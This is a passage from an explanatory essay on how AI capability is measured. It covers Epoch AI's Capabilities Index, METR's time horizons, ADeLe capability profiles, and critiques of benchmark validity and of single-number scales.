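$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet 3.5}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet 3.5}}}.$$

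Rescaling the original estimates makes one unit about 24 points and puts GPT-4 at 125. A later Epoch AI table, which includes many more results, puts it at 126. Rescaling preserves the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, just as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit does.

Fixing two models affects the published uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the two fixed models have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In the table with GPT-4 at 126, the 90% interval for GPT-5.1, which is very close to GPT-5, is about 2 points wide. The interval is over 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5, at 162, and almost 18 for the early LLaMA-7B, at 96.

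Epoch AI's index uses benchmark averages because many benchmarks publish only those, and requiring item results would have left a much narrower collection. But a model that solves the easy half of a benchmark gets the same average as one that solves a scattered half, though a statistical model of item results could show that the second pattern fits poorly. Truong and colleagues used item results to find faulty items, whereas the index can only adjust for a known error rate. For example, an earlier version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, had errors in 43% of the items in its first three tiers. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index rescales those scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. The index also adjusts for guessing, so that a random guesser gets zero. This serves the same purpose as the third IRT parameter, except that Epoch AI calculates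 the guessing rate beforehand instead of estimating it from the results.

Another difference is that each row in the SWE-bench table described one agent, while Epoch AI's row for a model can combine scores from different setups. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, the index takes the highest. Outside benchmarks often use different scaffolds (the programs around a model) for different models, so an estimate of a model's capability partly reflects its scaffolds.

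In September 2026 the index covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average. The Bayesian method also allows direct comparisons between two models, and gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

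### Reading a score on the index

A score of 174 is only meaningful in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The same gain can still correspond to very different improvements on different benchmarks. In the index's launch data, Epoch AI reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7% of a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition and 1% of FrontierMath. GPT-5, which scored 20 points higher on the index, solved 87% and 25%.

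The slope controls how quickly a model's score rises with its ability. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model's ability must rise by about 13 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but by 35 points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

These curves also qualify the FAQ's claim that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. By the reasoning behind Fisher information, a benchmark is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. For a leading model, that usually means a hard benchmark, but a score of zero on FrontierMath gives almost no information about a weak model's ability.

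Because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, a model's score can change when results arrive for other models. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in an early estimate to 169 by November. The new method typically changed scores by much less than three points, so most of the rise probably came from new data.

The index has the weakness shown in the coding and office example. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra first overall in that early estimate, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI also publishes the index for single domains, and in software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A domain score of 164 means that the model does as well on those benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 164. A company that used the general index to choose a model for programming would therefore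 have picked the wrong one, even though the index corrects for the difficulty of every benchmark in it.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates how well AI models can work on their own, measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to complete it, rather than estimating difficulty from the models' results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve for each agent to predict its chance of success from human task time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A horizon of four hours means that the agent should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, though the agent itself may take far less time.

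For an agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ and a task that takes a person a time $t$, the predicted chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big).$$

This is a two-parameter IRT model in which the agent's ability is the logarithm of its horizon and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of the human time. The slope $\beta$, however, belongs to the agent and not to the item. Solving for the task length at any success rate gives the formula that METR (2026) uses:

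$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

An agent's 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is its 50% horizon and $\beta$ is its slope. Because agents have different slopes, their curves can cross. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes, while one with a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. The first agent is better only for someone who can tolerate many failures. The Rasch model and the ECI formula don't allow this reversal because they give each agent a single number.

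METR fixes the task difficulties in advance, so it can fit each agent separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves the older models' horizons unchanged, unlike on the ECI, and two agents can be compared without shared tasks as long as the times people take on their tasks are comparable. To get a confidence interval, METR resamples the data many times, first by family of related tasks, then by task, then by attempt, and refits the curve each time. Sampling whole families allows for correlated results on related tasks. Until March 2026, the fitting program mistakenly added a penalty to the fit, so its estimates of the horizon and slope were not the ones with the highest likelihood.

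The two scales have moved together. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation between models in the logarithm of the time horizon. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 points on the ECI. This is close to the 5 points that Epoch AI gave as a rough guide when it launched the index. The two scales now agree partly because the ECI includes METR's time horizons as one of its benchmarks.

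A horizon in hours is easier to understand than 174 points, but it still depends on the tasks. Two tasks that each take an expert an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent if one has clear instructions and an automatic check and the other depends on knowing what a colleague wants. Suppose an agent solves half of all two-hour coding tasks and half of all ten-minute office tasks. Its horizon is two hours for coding and ten minutes for office work, and a mixture of the two would give a figure in between. METR's confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty, because they come from redrawing tasks from a suite, which can't produce a kind of work the suite lacks.

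The suite has also had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, so it had to estimate the difficulty of the other 26. The results changed with the new suite, and METR attributed only a small share of the change to its new testing software.

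By February, METR (2026) considered even the expanded suite nearly saturated. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This is because short tasks reveal little about a strong agent. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 1 would solve 99% of ten-minute tasks, and about 24 of them would provide as much Fisher information about its horizon as one 16-hour task. The estimate for such an agent therefore depends mainly on a few long tasks, and METR never timed people on most of them. Adding longer tasks would fix the shortage of informative tasks, but timing an expert on a task that takes several weeks is expensive even once.

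## The case for a profile of separate abilities

METR rates the difficulty of its tasks only by how long a person needs to complete them. Other researchers rate each item on many scales, one for each ability it requires, and then estimate a system's ability on each scale to produce a capability profile. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes a detailed method of this kind, called ADeLe.

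They begin with DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. That average gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest, and it poorly predicts results on other mathematics tests. They conclude that an aggregate score depends on both the benchmark and the system, so it can't be used to estimate what the system can do.

Item response theory avoids this, but its estimates depend on the population of systems tested, and AI developers replace much of that population every few months. The ADeLe Team also point out that statistical methods that look for separate abilities in the results depend on differences between systems. If every model of one generation can do something, or none can, these methods don't detect the ability. As a result, studies of different models and benchmarks have found one, two or three underlying abilities.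 Psychologists have less trouble with this because the structure of human abilities is fairly stable.

### Rating what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the abilities before looking at any results. Of their 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe, five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science and everyday facts, and two cover other features that make an item hard. Each scale has a rubric that describes every level from 0 to 5+ and gives three example items for each level. An item's rating on a scale is its demand level.

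Suppose a logic puzzle links five groups, A to E, through statements such as "all A are B" and "no C are D", and then asks how A and E are related. It might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. In another test item, someone moves Sally's marble while she is away, and the question is where she will look for it. This item might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

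To make levels comparable between scales, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve an item of level $l$, or one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. They also want ratios to be meaningful, so that level 4 demands twice as much as level 2. These requirements are hard to meet because they set the levels by judgement, without giving the items to large samples of people.

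They then collected 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate every question on all 18 scales, which produced 289,944 ratings. They chose only benchmarks on which models of roughly GPT-4's strength scored below 75%. They also removed questions that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous, subjective or having a wrong answer in the benchmark, and questions on which two grading models disagreed.

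### From success rates to abilities

Few questions require only one ability. To measure a system's knowledge of natural science at level 3, Zhou and colleagues take the items that have level 3 for natural science and no higher level on any other scale. They record the share of these items the system solves, repeat this for each level and fit a logistic curve:

$$p(l) = \sigma\big(k\,(a - l)\big).$$

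Here $a$ is the system's ability, meaning the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, and $k$ is the slope. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of the demand level. The calculation uses no other system's results, so adding new models doesn't change old profiles.

Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It solved 62% of the 3,785 items used for that estimate. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at level 5 and its ability would stay the same.

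Copying old items is a mild change, though. If new items at level 5 for natural science also required more reasoning than the old ones, the success rate at that level would fall. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their curves depend on how the demands correlate within their collection. When they removed most of the near-duplicates, leaving 6,179 items, the profiles hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the remaining items came from the same 20 benchmarks.

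The highest ability estimates also depend on an assumption. The scale has no separate levels above 5, so the fitting program adds an imaginary result, a success rate of zero at level 20, and gives it half the total weight. Some of the strongest models have estimated abilities well above 5, and these extrapolated values would change if the imaginary point were different.

### Comparing a profile with an item

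Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is two levels too low. The system's abilities add up to 9 and the item's demands to 5, so someone comparing only the totals would predict success. The profile also provides a testable explanation, because the system should do better on a version of the item with a lower second demand.

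This explanation is right only if the ratings separate ability from other causes of success and failure. Three scales that Zhou and colleagues call extraneous are meant to do this.

Atypicality is how unlikely the item, or one much like it, is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests. A model may solve a familiar problem from memory, and a tester who ignored this would overestimate its reasoning.

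Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Suppose a test contains ten easy sums and gives credit only if all ten are right. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get credit about 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder than in a single sum. Volume is similar to METR's measure of difficulty, but GPT-4o rates volume from a rubric, while METR times people where it can.

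Unguessability is the percentage chance of getting the item wrong by guessing. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options and 100 for a good open question. Zhou and colleagues count it separately from the 18 scales and give systems no ability score for it, because it isn't a demand that a system can meet. These three features alone predict a fair share of the models' successes, which is a problem for benchmarks meant to measure reasoning or knowledge.

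### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The ratings can also help show whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. A test of logical reasoning should have items that require several levels of logical reasoning, or it can't separate weak reasoners from strong ones. The items should also require little of other abilities, or a system may fail because it lacks one of those instead.

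Many benchmarks do badly on one or both of these criteria. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its items also require considerable ability on most of the other scales. TimeQA tests reasoning about the timing of events, but its items require such similar levels of this ability that its scores would barely reflect a model's improvement.

The ADeLe Team summarise these failings as a percentage for each of 14 benchmarks. They count the abilities that the developers claimed to measure and that the ratings show the benchmark does measure, then divide by the number that meet either condition. SciBench, a set of scientific problems, scored highest, with two abilities out of five, or 40%. Nine benchmarks scored 0%. This standard is harsh, because a benchmark can require the ability its developers named and still get no credit if its items require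 levels of that ability that are too similar. The result also depends on how someone translates a developer's loose claim, such as "problem-solving", into ADeLe's abilities.

The ratings are more persuasive where they explain conflicting results. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a 14-billion-parameter one by training the smaller model on R1's output. The smaller model solves nearly everything in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. On the olympiad problems in OlymMATH, it solves 61.8% of the easy half and 13.3% of the hard half. These results could be cited as proof either that the model can reason or that it can't. According to Zhou and colleagues, most of the easy OlymMATH problems require reasoning at about level 3 and most of the hard ones at level 4. The model's ability lies in this range, where its success rate falls fastest as problems get harder, so one level makes a large difference.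 Some much stronger and much weaker models lost fewer than ten percentage points between the two halves.

In another case, the RIMO benchmark, models did worse on olympiad problems that require proofs than on those with numerical answers. The ratings suggest that the lower score may reflect several weaknesses at once, although the benchmark's developers attributed it to weak mathematical reasoning. The proofs demand only moderately more reasoning, but noticeably more skill in comprehension, written expression and monitoring one's own thinking. The grading method also differs between the two sets.

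### How size and training changed the profiles

Zhou and colleagues compared 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four distilled models from DeepSeek. The weakest, OpenAI's Babbage-002, solved 10% of the items, and the strongest, o1, solved 84%.

Larger models had more knowledge than small or distilled ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and quantitative problems, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. These gains appeared even in a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. The result for understanding other minds is less certain because it comes from only about 300 items. In both the Meta and DeepSeek families, the largest model did little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

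Two of the models had almost the same average, with DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model solving 69.8% of the items and Llama-3.1-405B solving 68.3%. Based on the general pattern, the small model is probably better at reasoning and the large one probably knows more. If so, a company that wants to answer factual questions should choose a different model from one that wants to solve logic puzzles, but the averages make the choice look unimportant.

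### Three other profiles

*A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues published in October 2025, defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from decades of test results. It adapts human tests to measure these domains and gives levels as percentages. GPT-5 had an uneven profile, strong in knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories.

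Hendrycks and colleagues then average the ten domains of their profile into a single score, which is 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Like any equally weighted average, this score depends on how the researchers divided intelligence into domains. The ADeLe Team also object that without scales of demand, the percentage in each domain depends on how hard its test items are.

Google DeepMind released a cognitive framework in March 2026 with another set of abilities, also derived from theory. The ADeLe Team consider it better grounded than *A Definition of AGI*, but object that it too lacks general scales for comparing what a system can do with what a task requires.

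The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They cover nine human abilities, including language, creativity and manipulating objects, with five levels for each and no overall score. Experts decide which level AI has reached, whereas ADeLe calculates a system's abilities from its results. Experts can rate abilities that lack good tests, such as many physical skills, and a minister can understand the levels without knowing statistics. But a reader who disagrees with a rating can't recalculate it from a table of results. The ADeLe Team think the indicators could complement their own account with a simpler one, mainly for policymakers.

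### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

A system might recognise a person by face or by voice, so strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in the other. Other tasks don't allow this. Any rule for combining abilities, whether to predict success on an item or to calculate a total, therefore depends on an assumption about whether one ability can compensate for another.

With ten equally weighted domains, a model with no long-term memory at all could still score 90% on the total in *A Definition of AGI*. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats this as a flaw and combines the same ten results in a way that penalises unevenness. GPT-5 then scores only about 24%. The calculation uses generalised means, a family of averages with an adjustable parameter $r$:

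$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}.$$

When $r = 1$, this is the ordinary average, so a high value fully makes up for a low one. As $r$ falls, low values count for more. At $r = 0$, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and when $r$ is very negative, only the lowest value matters.

Zhou and colleagues tried the same family of averages for forecasting success on single items. They turn each gap between ability and demand into a probability, $p_i = \sigma(a_i - d_i)$, and average the results. For the system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and the item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If we leave out their additional term for guessing, the forecast depends heavily on $r$:

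| Rule for combining | Forecast of success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average, $r = 1$ | 67% |
| $r = 0.25$ | 57% |
| Geometric mean, $r = 0$ | 52% |
| Lowest value only | 12% |

Only the last rule matches their verbal prediction that the system will fail. But of the three averages in the table, the one with $r = 0.25$ best separated the models' successes from their failures. The differences were small, so the test doesn't establish how far abilities can compensate for one another. A single value of $r$ for all items is probably too simple. For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program on each model's results to learn how the demands combine. These forecasts are more accurate than the formula's, but any one failure is then harder to explain than in the example with four abilities.

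### Who chooses the abilities, and who rates them

Zhou and colleagues adapted their list of cognitive abilities from an earlier one that drew on human psychology, animal research and AI. They dropped the abilities that don't apply to text, such as hearing, and split others after several rounds of discussion. They accept that every such list reflects a particular culture.

The choice of abilities affects what a profile can reveal. Long-term memory is GPT-5's most serious weakness in *A Definition of AGI*, but ADeLe has no memory scale, so its profile would not show this weakness as a low score. Adding a memory scale could also change the existing results. Each ability's curve uses only items on which no other demand is higher, so some items that now count towards reasoning would be excluded because they require more memory than reasoning.

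There is some evidence that these 18 abilities are a reasonable choice. GPT-4o also rated the items by two rival schemes, one of them Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. Both schemes predicted the models' results less well than ADeLe or simply asking GPT-4o how difficult each item was. But six of ADeLe's scales predicted the results almost as well as all 18, and some of the 18 overlap heavily. The ADeLe Team now consider the initial list fairly unimportant, as long as researchers test it against real results and keep the scales that matter for a given model and set of tasks.

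The ratings are good but not precise. Five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. They then met to resolve large disagreements. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 when ratings are identical and about 0 when they differ as much as random ratings would. Agreement among the human raters was 0.83 before the meeting, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings was 0.86. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. But with two sets of ratings and six levels, 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of almost one level. If ability and demand are equal, an error of one level changes the forecast from 50% to 27% or 73%.

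Some errors are larger. For a biology question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters gave level 0 for applied science, which covers fields such as medicine and engineering, and GPT-4o gave level 4. Random errors of this kind blur a success curve without moving it much, because each curve uses hundreds or thousands of items. A consistent tendency to rate too high would shift the measured abilities, and adding items wouldn't correct it.

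Zhou and colleagues also found almost no relation, on average, between GPT-4o's disagreements with human raters and its own failures, which suggests that it doesn't generally underrate the difficulty of items it would get wrong. Ratings by DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human ones nearly as well, at 0.83, while a much smaller Llama model reached 0.74. The method therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o, but it needs a capable model. The human ratings came from the paper's own authors, so independent raters would be a stronger check.

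### Newer models and agents

The 15 profiles describe models that developers have long since replaced. The strongest, o1, was more than a year old when the *Nature* paper appeared. It solved 84% of the items, so current models would probably solve nearly all of them, and the collection has very few good items at level 5 or above to distinguish those models. Zhou and colleagues suggest a second set of rubrics that would divide the items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10. This would keep old and new results on one scale, but someone would have to find or write the harder items and check that the raters can tell level 7 from level 8. ADeLe Team members at Microsoft report that GPT-5, which is not among the 15 models, shows the same kinds of gain from reasoning training as o1.

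Extending the profiles to agents is harder. The items are self-contained text questions, and only a modest number require anything like interacting with a changing environment or adapting to new results. The rubrics have no scale for using tools, and they leave out vision and most of navigation. A profile would also have to describe the whole agent, because the scaffold can change which abilities matter. An agent with a calculator needs less arithmetic, and one with web search can look up a fact that its model never learned. An item that demands level 4 knowledge still does so when the agent can search, but the agent can meet that demand in a way the model alone could not. The ADeLe team has asked other researchers to help build versions for newer models and for systems that see or act in the physical world.

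## The case against a single number

A capability profile can be averaged into one total, as *A Definition of AGI* does with its ten domains. Some critics object that such a total has no clear meaning until someone explains what capability is and how it leads to right answers. Others object that a point gained at the low end of the scale need not be worth the same as one gained at the high end. A third objection comes from voting theory. If a benchmark's tasks are treated as voters, any rule for merging their rankings provably gives up some property that seems essential.

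### What a score assumes about capability

Anyone who treats an agent's score of 86% on a coding test as its coding ability is assuming something about how ability produces right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson complain that evaluators rarely state these assumptions. They describe five possible theories of capability, all from the study of human test-takers, including classical test theory, which underlies the plain average, and item response theory (IRT).

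A *cognitive diagnostic model* lists separate skills, and a system has either mastered a skill or not. The sum 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires addition and subtraction. If an item requires every skill on its list, the chance of success is

$$p = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{with all the required skills,} \\ g & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the chance of a slip and $g$ the chance of a lucky guess. With $s = 0.1$ and $g = 0.2$, a system that can add but not subtract solves the sum 20% of the time. Another version of the model suits items with several routes to the answer. There, any one of the listed skills is enough, and a system with one of two skills succeeds 90% of the time. A wrong answer then suggests that the system lacks both skills, whereas in the stricter version it may lack only one.

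A *Bayesian network skill model* lets skills depend on one another, so evidence of poor reading lowers the estimate of every skill that builds on reading. *Response time models* also take into account how long a test-taker takes to answer. A slow answer may indicate effort in a person, but an AI system may be slow only because its server is busy, so Jo and Wilson suggest measuring the computation the system uses instead. Two agents with the same accuracy would then get different results if one needed a hundred times as much reasoning.

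### One set of answers, several conclusions

Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of theory matters. They gave seven small open-weight models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, eight simple tasks such as spotting sarcasm, choosing a rhyme and recommending a film. They asked each question in 20 wordings and analysed the answers, but not the response times, under four of the theories.

Plain averages and item response theory (IRT) mostly ranked the models in the same order, but equal averages could correspond to different IRT ability estimates. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category, but its IRT ability estimate was higher on the word task because those questions were harder.

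The estimates of separate skills diverged more. The models did badly at recommending films, and in the cognitive diagnostic model, given the skills that Jo and Wilson had assigned to each task, only weak social reasoning could explain this. Their Bayesian network included two more skills, world knowledge and retrieval, so a lack of world knowledge could explain the failures instead. Because the models had done comparatively well at spotting sarcasm, which also requires social reasoning, the network's estimate of their social reasoning was markedly higher. Depending on which analysis a developer saw, they might train the models to understand people better or teach them more about films.

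This result weakens the case for skill profiles more than the case for totals. Jo and Wilson drew up the list of skills themselves, and the two analyses disagreed because one list included skills that the other lacked. We can't tell from the answers alone which list is right. Averages and IRT, which don't need such a list, agreed fairly well about which model was better.

Rewording the questions changed some rankings. A model's accuracy on the original wording differed from its average over the new wordings by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. On questions about cause and intention, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each scored above a larger model from the same family on the original wording, but below it on average over the new wordings. In a brief test of GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, the differences were up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat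 larger on graduate-level science. Benchmarks usually include only one wording of each question, often written by the same few people, so their results can't separate a model's ability from its response to those writers' style.

Many engineers would say that they use benchmarks to see quickly whether a change to a model helped, and that a rough score is good enough for that. Others care only whether a score predicts what happens in use. Jo and Wilson accept both purposes, but they still want evaluators to state their assumptions on an Evaluation Card, because other people will reuse the score to make claims about progress or safety. Prediction seems to me the better defence, because evaluators can check a prediction against results without any theory of reasoning. This works for a company that wants to know how often an agent will fix bugs like those in the test. But when the work changes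 and nobody has results on the new kind, the company needs a reason to expect the old score to predict performance there, and a theory of capability could provide one.

### What benchmark developers claim

Most developers do not supply much of that reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well published benchmarks support the claims made for them. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the remaining papers, kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

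| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions covered a concept whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the quality being measured combined several abilities, which Bean and colleagues would prefer developers to measure separately. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

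Two of their examples show how a claim can go beyond what the test items support. They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but its developers also present it as a test of informal reasoning, for which it provides weaker evidence. Other developers take problems from AIME, a competition that bans calculators. People who set such problems choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is a poor guide to how a model would do on the same problems with larger numbers.

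Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark developers. The first four are to define what the benchmark measures, exclude other influences on the score, sample items representatively, and acknowledge the limits of any reused data. They also recommend checking whether models have trained on the items, using statistical methods to compare models, analysing errors, and arguing for the benchmark's validity.

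The counts are approximate, because agreement between two experts reading the same paper was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and it ended before most of today's agent tests existed. A benchmark with no argument for its validity may still be valid, but readers have to work out for themselves what its scores are evidence for.

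### Networks of constructs and uses of scores

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what such an argument should contain. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) applies their main positions to language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a quality such as reasoning gets its meaning from its relations to other qualities and to observable results. They called these relations a nomological network. A network for reasoning might include the prediction that systems with high reasoning scores also continue number sequences and solve logic puzzles well, and that reasoning scores correlate less with memory and even less with factual knowledge. If researchers find that scores on a reasoning benchmark correlate more strongly with knowledge tests than with other reasoning tests, either the benchmark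 or the network needs to change.

In 1989, Samuel Messick shifted attention to how people interpret and use a score. On this account, which Michael Kane later refined, a benchmark is valid only for particular interpretations and uses. A reasoning score might justify choosing a model to mark logic homework but not to give legal advice, which is less like the test and where mistakes do more harm. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity.

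Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models because Messick's offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. It is also more practical for AI than for people, since researchers can give one model hundreds of tests. Freiesleben would start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind *A Definition of AGI*, but accepts that abilities may be related differently in AI systems. Denny Borsboom takes the stricter view that a test is valid only if the quality it is meant to measure exists in the system and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for now, because researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers.

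Under the two older accounts, a single number has to meet different conditions. For Cronbach and Meehl, a total could measure general capability if the separate abilities were related as a theory of general capability predicts. For Messick, whether the total is good enough depends on its use. It might be good enough for deciding which agent to try first but useless for deciding whether to let that agent handle payments. A buyer with one decision to make will find Messick's condition easier to check, but it has to be checked again for each new use, and a general-purpose agent has no fixed list of uses. Researchers can combine the two approaches, since Kane accepted that claims about abstract qualities need the kind of network of theoretical relations that Cronbach and Meehl described.

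### A scale without a fixed unit

Even people who agree on what a score measures may not know how much a system has improved when its score rises. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI capability has a fixed unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but hardly 50% better. The value of a point also depends on the job. An autopilot that works 99% of the time may be as useless as one that works 90% of the time, while a system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts could be transformative.

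IRT doesn't remove the problem. In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends on the gap between ability $\theta$ and difficulty $z$. One can also write it with a strength $s = e^{\theta}$ and a resistance $d = e^{z}$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta - z)}} = \frac{s}{s+d}.$$

Three systems with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have strengths of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The two steps between them are equal on the ability scale, but on the strength scale the second is almost three times the first. Both versions predict success rates of 50%, 73% and 88% on an item of difficulty 0, and they agree on every other item too, so no test result could show which scale has the right spacing.

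Lewis rejects Epoch AI's description of its Capabilities Index as linear, because the spacing between values on the index comes from the logistic curve that Epoch AI chose for converting benchmark scores into capability. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the first step would take about 1.5 times as much as the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom, which fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve.

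A 100-point Elo lead gives the stronger side an expected score of about 64% at any level, but it doesn't show how much better that side is. Suppose one worker is 10% more productive than another. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always prefer the better worker, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. The same two workers would therefore have a large Elo gap with the first employer and a small one with the second. Ratings based on comparisons of models' office work likewise depend on how small a difference the judges can detect.

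METR measures its time horizon in minutes, which have a fixed length. Lewis reports 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis finds a logarithmic scale more plausible, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. On METR's tasks, the horizon doubles with roughly every 6-point gain in raw score, so steady gains in raw score look like exponential growth on a plot of the horizon in hours.

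Many uses of a score survive this criticism because they need only an order.

| Statement | What the scale must provide |
|---|---|
| Agent A is better than agent B | Order |
| The new version is an improvement | Order |
| An open model reached this level seven months after a closed one | Order, plus release dates |
| Progress sped up in 2024 | Equal units |
| Agent A is twice as capable as agent B | Equal units and a true zero |

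Even a ranking of agents by score is only probably right, since a test may be noisy or measure the wrong thing. Uneven units matter little to a buyer choosing between two agents, but a forecaster who extends a trend line needs the units to be even. Lewis concedes that people can often tell a large gap from a small one, and that some ways of stretching the scale would be absurd. Temperature measurement once had similar problems, because mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly between their fixed points. Physicists solved these problems by improving theory and instruments together, but Lewis doubts that capability researchers will do the same soon.

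The way a score is used can also give it a fixed unit. In the GDPval calculation, where an expert reviews a model's work and redoes the failures, each extra percentage point of success saves about four minutes per task, whether the model improves from 10% to 11% or from 90% to 91%. Lewis likewise considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. But this unit applies only to those tasks and that way of working, so the score still doesn't measure general capability.

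### Tasks as voters

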